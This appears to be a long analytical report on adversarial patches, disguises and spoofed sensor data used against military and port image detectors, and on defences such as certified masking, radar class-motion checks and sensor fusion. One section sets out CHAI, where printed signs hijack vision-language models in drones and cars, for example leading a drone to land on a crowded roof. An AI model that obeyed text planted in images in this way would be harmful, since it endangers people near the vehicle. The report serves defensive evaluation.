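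Zhang and colleagues at RAND tried a more drastic filter on their CIFAR-10 classifier, shuffling the pixels of every picture in a way that an attacker would find difficult to copy. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the network, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20%. If that figure is in percentage points, like the team's other losses, accuracy on unattacked pictures fell from 73% to about 53%. The loss is large because this type of network finds edges and shapes by comparing neighbouring pixels, and shuffling separates them. The team does not report the shuffled version's accuracy under attack, so it is hard to judge whether the protection justified the loss.

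The order of the shuffle must stay secret, but every drone that runs the network has to carry a copy. Someone who recovers the order from a wrecked drone can shuffle pictures in the same way and calculate an attack on the filter and the network together. The RAND team left the study of attackers who know the defence to future work.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, testers assume that the attacker knows the defence, and they design an attack to get round it. Defensive distillation, for example, seemed very effective until researchers tested it this way. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed it in 2016 and reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

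In defensive distillation, developers train a network with its raw scores divided by a large number, say 100, before the softmax function. They then train a second network, with the same division, to reproduce the first one's confidences, and remove the division for normal use. The second network has learned to produce much larger raw scores to make up for the division. A picture of a boat that would otherwise get scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes might now get 400, 200 and 100. The softmax function turns these scores into a confidence so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then both zero, so an attack that follows the gradient does not change the picture.

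Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2017 that distillation hid the gradient without making the network much harder to fool. They calculated their attacks from the raw scores, which still change when a pixel changes. The attacks succeeded every time, with or without distillation. A year later, they and Anish Athalye, who had led the turtle experiment, examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on missing or misleading gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly.

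RobustBench acknowledges that it is often unclear which defences make a network more robust and which only make particular attacks fail. AutoAttack's attacks are public and fixed, so developers could also tune a defence to them. RobustBench therefore accepts results from attacks written for a particular defence.

Two simple checks can reveal a flawed robustness test. An attack with no limit on how much it may change each pixel should always succeed, because it could replace an image of a warship with one of a ferry. If it sometimes fails, the attack is faulty, and the network's good results under smaller changes are weak evidence of robustness. A black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one also suggests a flawed test, because the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.

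### Spare networks and several image sizes

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defence for when an enemy steals the weights. The defender splits the training data into parts, trains a separate network on each and deploys only one. If that network's weights are stolen, the defender replaces it with one of the others, so the enemy no longer has the weights of the network in use.

The drawback is that each network learns from less data. In RAND's test, a network trained on all the pictures was 18% accurate under a black-box attack, while three networks trained on a third each were only 10% to 12% accurate. If the defender notices every theft immediately, the reserve is about 11% accurate both before and after a theft, whereas a single full network is 18% accurate before a theft and 8% after. On average, the reserve is better only if the probability of theft is above 70%. The team likewise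 recommends it only when a white-box attack is very likely. At these accuracies, all of the networks would be nearly useless under attack.

Training every spare network on all the data would avoid that loss, but the networks would probably be so similar that an attack made on a stolen one would also work on its replacement. In the team's earlier test, attacks made on a copy with the same design and training data worked almost as well as white-box attacks.

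Zhang and colleagues suggest defending against patches by enlarging and shrinking each image and using a separate network for each size. They expect a patch to fail at some sizes, which would reveal the object or at least produce contradictory results that a person could check. This is plausible because Hartnett and colleagues' patch stopped working when they shrank it by about a tenth. But the RAND team did not test the idea, and an attacker who expects this defence can optimise a patch for several sizes.

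Suppose a patch hides a vehicle from each of three networks in half of the images. If the networks fail independently, all three miss the vehicle in 12.5% of images. If the attacker has found a patch that makes them fail on the same images, all three could miss it in as many as 50%. The defender also has to run three networks, and if each independently raises a false alarm in 1% of images, at least one does so in almost 3%.

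Where this takes too much computing power, the team recommends a single network that can recognise a target from very few pixels. Shrinking an image taken from 100 feet to a quarter of its width leaves a patch with as few pixels as it would have from 400 feet, where RAND's patches no longer worked. An attacker would need a patch four times as wide to compensate. However, the network would be less accurate at distinguishing one type of vehicle from another.

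Comparing video frames can help in a similar way, since a boat whose label keeps switching between "yacht" and "attack boat" deserves a closer look. This is least useful against a pattern that keeps fooling the classifier while the boat stays at roughly the same angle. The RAND team also suggested combining neural networks with older software that looks for features chosen by engineers, but noted that digital attacks appear to work on those features too.

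### A guarantee against patches

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within certain limits can change the label. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) developed *PatchCleanser*, a certified defence against patches that works with any image classifier. It covers part of the picture with a blank square, called a mask, and has the classifier label the rest. It repeats this with the mask in, say, 36 positions, chosen so that at least one completely covers any patch up to a given size.

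If all 36 labels agree, the software accepts that label. Otherwise, it takes each picture whose label differs from the majority and adds a second mask in each of the 36 positions. If a picture keeps its label under every second mask, the software accepts that label. If no picture passes this test, the software uses the majority label.

Suppose a patch on a frigate makes the classifier answer "ferry", but the classifier would label the same frigate correctly under any two masks if the patch were absent. One of the first masks hides the patch, so the classifier labels that picture "frigate". If all 36 labels agree, they must all be "frigate". If "frigate" is in the minority, it passes the second test, because the patch stays hidden and no second mask changes the label. "Ferry" can never pass as a minority label, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back "frigate". The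 final answer is "frigate" in every case. The argument does not depend on how the attacker made the patch or how much the attacker knows, so it also holds for adaptive attacks.

On ImageNet, the method labelled 83.9% of unaltered photographs correctly. For 62.1% of the photographs, it guaranteed the correct label against any single square patch covering 2% of the picture. Developers can calculate the second figure only on test photographs, whose correct labels they know. At sea, nobody can check whether the classifier would recognise an unknown ship under every pair of masks, so the guarantee does not extend to that ship.

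Two per cent of the picture is also very little for a military target. RAND's four-foot patch would cover about 17% of a vehicle 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, seen from above. If the picture shows more of the surroundings, the patch takes up a smaller share, but so does the target. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a 2% mask could hide most of a boat 60 pixels long and 17 high. The guarantee does not apply to several separate patches, stripes over a whole truck or a faint overlay on the entire image, because no single mask can cover them. The method is also slow, because with 36 masks and 25 images a second, the classifier has to produce at least 900 labels a second for one camera.

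### Larger models and printed text

Making networks larger helps against faint perturbations, but with diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness to eight-step changes grows with network size and the amount of training data. They project that accuracy under attack will level off at around 90%, and that larger networks would need an impractical amount of computing power to get far beyond 74%. People would probably also reach only about 90%, because some of the changes make one object look like another in such small pictures.

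Larger models can also have weaknesses that small detectors lack. A vision-language model takes pictures and written instructions and answers in text. Developers want to use such models in drones and cars because they may cope better with situations missing from the training data. But these models can also read, and *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) shows that printed signs in the camera's view can mislead them. In one simulation, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and a sign made the model choose the roof crowded with people. The paper reports a success rate of up to 72.8% in this scenario. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1%, and 92% for a version run in a closed-loop flight simulator.

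Other systems did no better. The attack succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases against CloudTrack, which finds objects in a drone's images from a written description. When searching for a police car, it matched a civilian car with a sign that read "POLICE SANTA CRUZ". This is relabelling, and false registration numbers on an attack boat's hull might work the same way. In a physical test with a small robotic vehicle, the attack succeeded at least 87% of the time.

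The attack by Burbano and colleagues does not need the models' weights, but it assumes that the attacker can send the model test pictures and knows its task and written instructions. The words alone were not always enough. With people crossing the road, a sign that said "Proceed" had no effect on a driving model, but the model followed the same sign after the team slightly changed its colours. The team therefore used software to search for effective wording and appearance, and the resulting signs also worked on pictures not used in the search.

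In some of these tests, the model still recognised the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but inferred from the sign that it was safe to continue. Better object recognition would not have prevented that mistake. The team proposes filtering text out of images or checking it before the model acts on it, training models not to treat such text as instructions, and authenticating real instructions. A filter that removes all text would also remove ships' names and hull numbers, which are among the best clues to their identity.

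### Testing rules and research programmes

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* summarises it as requiring testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. The current text, from January 2023, calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. This is adaptive evaluation in principle, but the directive does not prescribe specific attacks or a minimum accuracy under attack. It also applies only to weapon systems, so a camera that merely labels boats for a port's staff would probably fall outside it.

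The directive is under revision. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing high-security AI systems. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a hasty revision might shorten testing or limit the human judgement of commanders and operators.

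The Pentagon's existing AI guidelines have had a mixed effect. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without monitoring, a navy may not notice that a new pattern is fooling its cameras. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February. The survey does not show how many of the projects had been through adversarial tests.

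RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British foreign ministry, recommends fallback options and recovery plans as well as more robust systems. It warns that an attack can be hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction, which could lead a government to blame the wrong party.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded both defences and attacks. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) sought defences against broad classes of attack. DARPA's *GARD* lists the public results, including a platform for repeatable tests, images for studying physical patches, and deliberately simple defences that researchers can practise breaking. GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024, and the Pentagon requested no money for it in 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI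 systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's central AI office, but whether any fielded system uses them is not public.

Its successor in this field, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), attacks systems instead of protecting them. DARPA's *SABER* explains that nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown. The programme is building a red team, which plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with a series of exercises.

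These exercises address several weaknesses of the published experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each lasts at least seven days, and the red team works with different levels of access, from white-box to none. The team can combine printed patches with cyberattacks and electronic warfare. DARPA also measures how much an attack degrades the decisions of a person supervising the system, which mAP does not measure. The programme focuses on small recognition models and excludes language models, so it will not test attacks like CHAI. The red team shares its findings with the systems' defenders, but the programme does not include making those systems more robust.

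The work is still at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so its work may continue until 2028. DARPA has classified the programme as secret and reviews anything participants want to publish, so outsiders may never learn how often the attacks succeeded.

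## Checking a shore camera's label against radar

Reifschneider tested how well printed patches can mislead a port's camera, and whether the port's radar tracks could expose a hostile boat that the camera misses or mislabels. Uncrewed boats have already attacked ports. In July 2026, three US boats carrying explosives hit the naval port at Bandar Abbas in Iran, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026).

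### The images and the three detectors

Reifschneider merged four public collections of ship pictures and added 261 images of uncrewed attack boats from websites and videos. The combined dataset has 25,262 images with 71,501 labelled vessels, so only about 1% of the images show the boats that the port most needs to recognise. He used pictures taken from ships for training only, and tested the detectors on views from shore. He also kept near-identical pictures, and frames from the same video, together in either the training or the test data. This makes the test fairer than TNO's, which used vehicles and terrain that were also in the training data.

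He trained three detectors on these images. He used two of them, a small and a large version of YOLO11, to make patches. He kept the third, a transformer-based detector called RT-DETR, aside to represent a system the attacker does not know. When attack boats had no patch or disguise, the detectors found 91% to 96% of them and labelled 84% to 96% of them correctly.

### Patches hid some boats but relabelled none

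The simulated patches were square prints on the hull, about a third as wide as the shorter side of the boat's bounding box. Reifschneider optimised them either to hide the boat or to have it labelled as a fishing boat or recreational craft. Like Athalye and colleagues with their turtle, he varied the viewing conditions during optimisation, including glare, spray and motion blur. The table shows the results in the mildest conditions, counting only boats that the detector had found without a patch:

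| Where the patch came from | Boats hidden | Boats given a harmless label |
|---|---|---|
| The detector under attack (white-box) | 18% and 23% | 0% |
| The other size of YOLO11 (grey-box) | 18% to 29% | 0% |
| YOLO11, used against RT-DETR (black-box) | 5% to 8% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 33 to 37 images. The 29% is probably ten boats out of 35, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 45%, and the 5% to 8% is two or three boats. The grey-box attack had the highest rate even though a white-box attacker knows more. Chance could easily explain this, since the white-box patch hid eight boats out of 35 on the same detector, a difference of two.

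At the most severe settings, glare and spray raised the rate at which the patches hid boats by up to 22 percentage points, while a rough sea made little difference. Reifschneider left out boats that the glare or spray would have hidden without a patch, so these extra misses come from the patch and the conditions together. Against RT-DETR, the rate never rose above 16.7%. He reports no results for a plain or random patch of the same size, so part of the effect may come simply from covering some of the hull.

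RT-DETR's good result doesn't mean that transformer detectors are safe. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) explains that attacks designed for convolutional detectors such as YOLO transfer poorly to transformers. Its own attack targets the part of a transformer that relates different areas of the image to one another, and it makes detection collapse with a change too faint to see. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that transformer classifiers were vulnerable even to patches made for convolutional detectors, but it did not test printed patches. An attacker who knew that the port used RT-DETR could use a copy of it to design a patch, an attack that Reifschneider did not try.

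### Why cars became buses but attack boats kept their label

The complete failure of relabelling is surprising because the same basic method had worked well on cars. In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) tried to make a traffic camera mistake a car for a bus, which a driver might do to get priority at traffic lights, for instance. They placed a patch on the bonnets of 1,084 cars in recorded video, and YOLOv5 labelled 94.6% of them "bus", compared with 4.2% for a patch of random colours.

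Some of these successes would be of little use against a port. YOLOv5 gave 12% of the cars two boxes, one labelled "car" and one labelled "bus". If a port's detector reported both a fishing boat and an attack boat in the same place, the system could still raise an alarm. But at least 82% of the cars lost their correct label altogether.

The patches were much less effective on detectors that Shapira and colleagues had not used to make them, relabelling 10% to 48% of cars. A patch made on three versions of YOLO relabelled 57% of cars on a fourth detector, Faster R-CNN. The team also reports that a patch made on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 relabelled 86% of cars on YOLOv5 but only 30% on YOLOv3. It would be strange for a patch to work worse on a detector it was made on than on one it was not, so the paper may have swapped the two figures.

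Their physical success rate of 96% comes from two remote-controlled toy cars, each filmed for three or four seconds as it drove towards the camera. The team also published a video of a real car but gave no success rate for it. The evidence for relabelling full-size vehicles in the open is therefore much weaker than the 96% figure suggests.

Relabelling is also harder than suppression because the attacker has to raise one score as well as lower another. Suppose a detector like YOLOv3 gives a boat an objectness of 0.9, a probability of 0.8 for "attack boat" and 0.05 for "fishing boat", and drops every box that scores below 0.5. Lowering the "attack boat" probability to 0.55 hides the boat, because 0.9 × 0.55 is 0.495. To relabel it, the patch must also raise the "fishing boat" probability from 0.05 to at least 0.56. If it doesn't raise that probability enough, the boat disappears from the screen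 and the radar can expose it. This fits Reifschneider's tests, in which boats that lost their correct box did not gain one with a harmless label.

He suggests that smaller targets, scarcer training data, and different detectors or viewing conditions may explain the contrast with cars, but he did not test these explanations separately. Target size probably matters. The smallest boats he attacked were 32 pixels across on their shorter side, so a typical patch on them was about 11 pixels wide. That is also the estimated width of RAND's patch from 400 feet, where it did not affect detection of the Jeep.

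The training data could matter in two ways. The collection has few labelled fishing boats, and its recreational speedboats appear only in pictures taken from other vessels. A detector trained on few or no shore views of a type of boat may be hard to push towards that label. The attack-boat pictures could also share backgrounds or a level of image quality that sets them apart from the other collections. If the detectors learned to rely on such clues, as SAR networks seem to do with the ground around a vehicle, a patch on the hull would leave those clues intact. Blanking out the boats in the test pictures would show whether the detectors rely on them.

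Another possibility is that the attack was too weak. When Shapira and colleagues changed one step of their method, the share of cars labelled "bus" fell from 94.6% to 55.3%. Reifschneider tried one method and acknowledges that his result does not show that relabelling is impossible at sea. The Norwegian camouflage did make classifiers label frigates as civilian, but those classifiers had only two labels.

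Zero successes in 420 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below 0.7% with 95% confidence. But the total fits 33, 35 and 37 images for the three detectors, with four attempts per image (patches from two models, each with two false labels), so the same few dozen boats probably appear repeatedly. If 37 different boats count once each, the true rate could be as high as 7.8%.

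### A disguised boat has a matching radar track

For a port with radar, whether an attack hides a boat or relabels it matters more than the attack's exact success rate. Checking that the camera has detected every boat on radar can expose a hidden boat but not a relabelled one. This check also covers boats that the camera misses because of fog or a fault.

Reifschneider assumes that this check works and does not measure its performance. Real radars miss some boats, and Solace Global, a security consultancy, notes that uncrewed boats are harder to detect because they are small and low in the water. The software can also match a track to the wrong boat in crowded water. If the camera misses 5% of ordinary craft and 200 pass in a day, the check will raise ten false alarms. Waiting for several camera images before raising an alarm would remove some of these, but the camera may miss a boat in strong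 glare for many images in a row.

Even a perfect radar check for whether a boat is present won't catch an attacker's boat that the camera has labelled harmless. An attacker can try to get this label by making the boat look like ordinary traffic, which, unlike designing an adversarial patch, requires no knowledge of the neural network.

The Houthis, the armed group that controls much of northern Yemen, used such a disguise against the cargo ship *Tutor* in the Red Sea on 12 June 2024. Video in TWZ's *First Look At Houthi Kamikaze Drone Boat That Struck Cargo Ship* shows a small boat with what appear to be dummies on board. Three guards on the ship, one with binoculars and two with rifles, watched it approach for about 30 seconds without firing. The boat hit the ship and flooded its engine room, and one sailor was still missing when TWZ published the article.

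The security firm Ambrey described similar disguises in its assessment of the attack, quoted by TWZ. Houthi boats often look like the fishing vessels common in the area. Dummies also make a defender more reluctant to shoot, since firing at a crewed boat could kill people. Fenix Insight's *Houthi Skiff-type one-way attack uncrewed surface vessel* (2025) describes the use of a fishing skiff as a probable attempt to blend in. The British maritime security centre UKMTO has warned that such boats can at first look like crewed motor boats from a distance, according to The National (2024).

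The *Tutor* attack shows that guards may not act against a disguised boat in time, but it does not show whether a detector would have labelled the boat "fishing boat". Reifschneider did not test disguised boats on his detectors either. He assumes the disguise has worked and asks what the radar can add. This is sensible for testing the next layer of defence, but it means nobody can compare the success rate of disguises with the 5% to 29% for patches.

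### Comparing the label with the boat's movement

The next layer is a class-motion check, which tests whether the boat moves as its label implies. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, an earlier version of this check for self-driving cars. The software follows the box that a detector draws round an object and predicts the object's class from how the box moves and changes shape. If the detector labels something "person" but the box behaves like a car's, the software raises an alarm.

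PercepGuard detected up to 99% of patch attacks when the attackers did not know about it, with false alarms in at most 5% of cases. Detection fell to 85.6% when the attackers did know, because a patch can also change the shape of the bounding box. Man and colleagues then added data such as the speed of the car carrying the camera, and detection in simulated driving returned to 99%. In trials with screens and projectors on real roads, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

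Reifschneider measures movement by radar instead, so a patch or disguise cannot alter both sides of the comparison. He also had no radar tracks of attack boats to train his software on, so it learns how harmless boats of each class normally move and raises an alarm when a boat exceeds the limits for its class.

One check uses the boat's speed, and the other uses its closing rate, which is how quickly its distance to a protected berth or anchored ship shrinks. A boat that goes from 4 to 3.5 nautical miles from the berth in two minutes has closed at 15 knots. Closing rate has an advantage over speed because many pleasure boats travel fast near a port, but far fewer head quickly towards a particular berth.

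Reifschneider set the limits using AIS tracks from the US coast in the first week of June 2023 as a substitute for radar. He chose limits at which each check would raise a false alarm on about 5% of harmless boats in a separate set of tracks. No recorded track of an attack is public, so he made hybrid tracks that begin with a harmless boat's real approach and end with a simulated run at constant speed towards the berth.

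The table gives the results for boats labelled "recreational" that begin a straight run within four nautical miles:

| Check | Detected at 15 knots | Detected at 20 knots | Detected at 30 knots | False alarms, all boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12% | 12% | 96% | 2.8% |
| Closing rate | 94% | 95% | 99% | 4.3% |
| Either | 93% | 94% | 99% | 4.9% |
| Closing rate, same limit for every class | 91% | 90% | 94% | 5.1% |

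The speed check does badly at 15 and 20 knots because ordinary pleasure boats often go that fast, so its limit has to be higher. Even the 12% overstates its performance, since most of those alarms also occur on the recorded trips without any attack. The combined check scores slightly lower than closing rate alone because it includes one track that the closing-rate check could not assess.

The check was almost bound to catch a boat heading straight for the berth at 15 knots, because such a boat closes at about 15 knots and the limit for recreational craft is lower. In effect, the study measured how seldom harmless boats approach a berth that quickly, so the false-alarm rate is as important a result as the 94% to 95% detection rate.

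Reifschneider also tried programs that combine speed, acceleration, turning and other measurements into one score. The best was an isolation forest, which looks for tracks that are easy to separate from the rest. It caught about 80% of the attacks at 15 and 20 knots, while some of the others caught less than 10%. A likely reason is that a straight, steady run is unusual only in its closing rate, and the other measurements dilute that signal.

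When every class had the same closing-rate limit, whatever the camera's label (bottom row of the table), detection of supposed recreational craft fell by only three to five percentage points, so most of the protection comes from the radar and from knowing where the berth is. The label is still useful for other traffic. Ferries routinely approach berths quickly, and with the common limit the check raised a false alarm on 12 of 151 ferries.

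### False alarms and warning time

The false-alarm rate was 4.9% overall but much higher for recreational craft. Of the 757 harmless approaches in the final test, 37 set off at least one of the two checks, and 31 of those were by recreational craft. That is 12.3% of the 253 recreational approaches, compared with 1.2% of all the others. The port can't simply ignore alarms for this class, because a speedboat is the most plausible disguise for a fast attack boat.

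At a marina where 100 pleasure boats a day come near the protected berth, a false-alarm rate of 12.3% means about 12 a day, or nearly 4,500 a year. Boats that come especially close may cause more. The closing-rate check raised a false alarm on 31% of the recorded trips Reifschneider used to build his attacks, and those trips came closer to the berth than most. He recommends using the checks to decide which boats deserve attention first, not to trigger weapons. An operator could respond to an alarm by zooming in with the camera or calling the boat by radio.

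An alarm also has to give patrol boats enough time to respond. When the simulated attack began at 6 or 12 nautical miles, the closing-rate check caught 97% to 100% of boats travelling at 15 and 20 knots and left 15 to 21 minutes to respond. For boats travelling at 30 knots from 6 nautical miles, the median warning was nine minutes. Warning can be much shorter on other approaches, so each port has to compare it with the time its own patrol boats need.

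These figures are weak evidence of how the check would perform in service. The 121 simulated attacks at the speeds typical of each class come from only 56 recorded trips, with too few fishing and sailing boats to judge either class separately. The simulated boats change speed instantly and then hold it, which real boats do not. AIS leaves out the many small craft that carry no transponder, and these may move differently from the boats used to set the limits. A real radar would add noise, gaps and false tracks, and the study assumes that the software always matches each track to the right camera detection.

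The checks are also not guaranteed to catch an attacker who knows about them and adapts. Reifschneider tested several adaptations and found that the two checks partly make up for each other's gaps. He concludes that they restrict how a hostile boat can approach and can force it to take longer, which gives lookouts and patrols more time to notice it. He withheld the trained detectors, the motion models and the detailed patch designs to avoid helping attackers. He proposes testing the checks next on camera and radar recordings of the same boats, then in trials at sea with disguised and patched hulls.

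## What combining sensors prevents and how it fails

Suppose a port has three sensors, and each misses 10% of boats, independently of the others. The port accepts a boat as real only if at least two sensors report it. If *p* is the share of boats that each sensor misses, the share that this two-of-three vote misses is:

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With *p* at 0.1, the vote misses 2.8% of boats, while each sensor alone misses 10%. If an attacker hides a boat completely from one sensor, the vote detects it only when both of the others report it. They do so 81% of the time, so the vote misses 19% of these boats, nearly twice as many as either working sensor would miss alone.

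The port could instead raise an alarm whenever any sensor reports a boat. This rule misses 0.1% of boats normally and 1% when one sensor is defeated, but it produces more false alarms. If each sensor reports a boat in 5% of checks on empty water, the any-sensor rule gives a false alarm in 14% of those checks and the vote in 0.7%. An attacker who can insert false boats into one sensor's data can set off the any-sensor alarm at will. The vote would accept such a boat about 10% of the time, when at least one of the other sensors also wrongly reported a boat.

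All of these figures assume that the sensors fail independently. But a small boat low in the water can be hard for both a camera and a radar to detect in a rough sea, and sensors may share a power supply or a computer. Suppose that such a common cause hides 5% of boats from all three sensors at once, while each sensor still misses 10% in total:

| Situation | Missed by the two-of-three vote | Missed by the any-sensor alarm |
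|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Independent failures, one sensor defeated | 19% | 1% |
| Common cause for half of the misses | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Common cause, one sensor defeated | 15% | 5.3% |

The common cause makes the any-sensor alarm miss 50 times as many boats, and a fourth sensor with the same weakness would barely help. Adding a sensor that fails for different reasons is more useful. In their scenario for RAND, Zhang and colleagues combined a camera and SAR with signals intelligence, which intercepts radio and radar transmissions. Paint does not change what a vehicle transmits, but a crew can defeat this sensor by keeping its radios off, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.

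The calculation also covers only whether a boat is present. In Reifschneider's study, the camera provides the port's only usable vote on the boat's type, and the port's class-motion check can only test whether the radar track fits the camera's label.

### Cross-checking a camera, radar and AIS at sea

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tested Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), a system that cross-checks the camera picture, radar display and AIS chart for people who steer an uncrewed vessel from shore. They recorded all three on an uncrewed boat off Plymouth in south-west England, and trained a separate YOLOv8 detector to find vessels in each.

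The software then runs three checks on every contact, which is their term for a reported object. One check looks for a matching contact from another source. Another compares the positions, after converting the radar position into a place in the camera picture. The last compares the vessel's size in its AIS message with the size of its radar echo, so a buoy that transmits the data of an oil tanker should fail. Each check raises or lowers the detector's confidence by a fixed amount:

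$$C = \min\Big(\max\Big(C_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\delta_k s_k,\ 0\Big),\ 1\Big)$$

$C_0$ is the detector's own confidence, $\delta_k$ is the amount that check *k* adds or subtracts, and $s_k$ is +1 if the contact passes the check and −1 if it fails. The outer functions keep the result between 0 and 1. If every amount is 0.3, a false contact with a confidence of 0.7 that fails all three checks drops to 0, and a real contact with a confidence of 0.6 that passes all three rises to 1. The developers choose these amounts, so the new score, like the old one, is not a measured probability.

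The team measured success by "loss", the gap between the confidence and the truth. A real contact should have a confidence of 1 and an invented one a confidence of 0. The main measure squares each gap and takes the average, so an invented contact with a confidence of 0.7 adds 0.49. Lower values are better:

| Test | Detectors alone | With cross-checks | Detectors with another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
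| Real contacts, no attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | – |
| Perturbation | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch in the camera picture | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | – |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | – |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |

Walter and colleagues report reductions in loss of up to 35% for perturbations and up to 100% for patches and false signals. The patch was a best case for fusion because it made the camera's detector report a vessel that did not exist. Neither radar nor AIS had a matching contact, so the checks reduced confidence in the detection to zero every time. Adversarial training, for which the team added 197 patches to the training data, helped much less.

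The 35% reduction for perturbations is less useful than it sounds. Without squaring, the average confidence in the invented contacts fell only from 0.69 to 0.54. At least half of them still scored about 0.46 or more, above the 0.3 threshold the team had set for its detectors to report a contact. Compressing the image as a JPEG gave better results, but compression works only against perturbations and has the same weaknesses as other image filters.

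The result was probably weaker partly because the perturbation targeted the AIS and radar detectors together, so the false contacts could confirm each other. The software also combines all three displays into a single image before the detectors analyse it, so an attacker who can alter that image can reach every source at once.

False confirmation may also explain the results for AIS and radar signals. The defence reduced the loss by 100% only when there was a single false contact. With three, it reduced the loss by just 20%, and the average confidence in the false contacts was still 0.69. The team writes that the defence becomes more effective as the number of false contacts grows, because it has more information for its checks. That fits the change from three false contacts to five, but not the rise in loss from 0.00 with one to 0.51 with three.

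Every attack in the study created false contacts. The team suggests that the checks could also help against patches that hide or relabel a vessel, but did not test this, and the checks might do harm when a vessel is hidden. Suppose a real attack boat carries no AIS transponder and returns too weak an echo for the radar detector. The camera's detector finds it with a confidence of 0.7, but the contact has no match in the radar or AIS data. If it fails two checks that each subtract 0.3, its confidence drops to 0.1, and a correct detection looks like an attack on the camera. Developers can limit this by lowering the confidence only when the other sensor should have detected the vessel, but they then have to predict which boats a radar will miss.

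There is a hint of this problem in the test without an attack. In 300 scenes with real contacts, the average confidence rose from 0.62 to 0.75, so the checks usually helped. But the results also became more spread out, and the reported range implies that at least one was 0.23 or lower, although the detectors alone were set to report nothing below 0.3. The study does not report how many real vessels had lower confidence scores after the checks.

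The size check would also do little against the disguises that matter most to a port. It can expose a buoy labelled as a tanker, but not an attack boat built from a fishing skiff and labelled as one, because its size matches the label.

### One corrupted source can overrule the others

The Plymouth system keeps its detectors separate and compares their results. Developers can instead train a single network on all the sensors together. This often improves accuracy, because the network can combine faint clues from several sources before classifying an object, but it also lets a fault in one source affect the combined result.

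Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, explain the problem with a linear model of two sensors, for instance a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses:

$$y = (w_1z_1 + g_1z_3) + (w_2z_2 + g_2z_3), \qquad g_1 + g_2 = w_3$$

Here $z_1$ is information that only the camera records, such as colour, and $z_2$ is information that only the lidar records, such as exact distance. Both sensors record $z_3$, perhaps the object's outline. The model can divide the outline's correct weight, $w_3$, between the sensors in any way, because every division gives the same answer on clean data.

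If $w_3$ is 10, training could give the camera's copy of the outline a weight of 1 and the lidar's copy a weight of 9. A fault that changes the outline measurement by 0.5 then moves the score by 0.5 if it is in the camera and by 4.5 if it is in the lidar. The model has two sensors but depends almost entirely on the lidar, and a test on clean data would not reveal this.

An even division is not always the safest either. Suppose the camera's own information has a weight of 6 and the lidar's a weight of 2. Random noise of typical size 1 in all of one sensor's measurements then moves the score by about 7.8 if it affects the camera and 5.4 if it affects the lidar. To make the worse of the two as small as possible, the model should set the camera's share of the outline to:

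$$g_1 = \frac{w_3}{2}\left(1 + \frac{w_2^2 - w_1^2}{w_3^2}\right)$$

This gives 3.4 for the camera and 6.6 for the lidar, and noise in either sensor then moves the score by 6.9. Nothing in ordinary training steers the model toward this division.

Kim and Ghosh found a similar imbalance in a real network that detects cars from camera and lidar data. They added heavy random noise to one sensor at a time, typically 191 of the 255 brightness steps in the camera image or 15 centimetres in the lidar's measurements. For the cars that were easiest to detect, average precision fell from 0.76 to 0.47 with noise in one sensor, but only to about 0.74 with noise in the other. Training the network on data with noise in one sensor at a time raised the 0.47 score to 0.72, with almost no loss on clean data. Training with noise in both sensors at once raised it only to 0.62.

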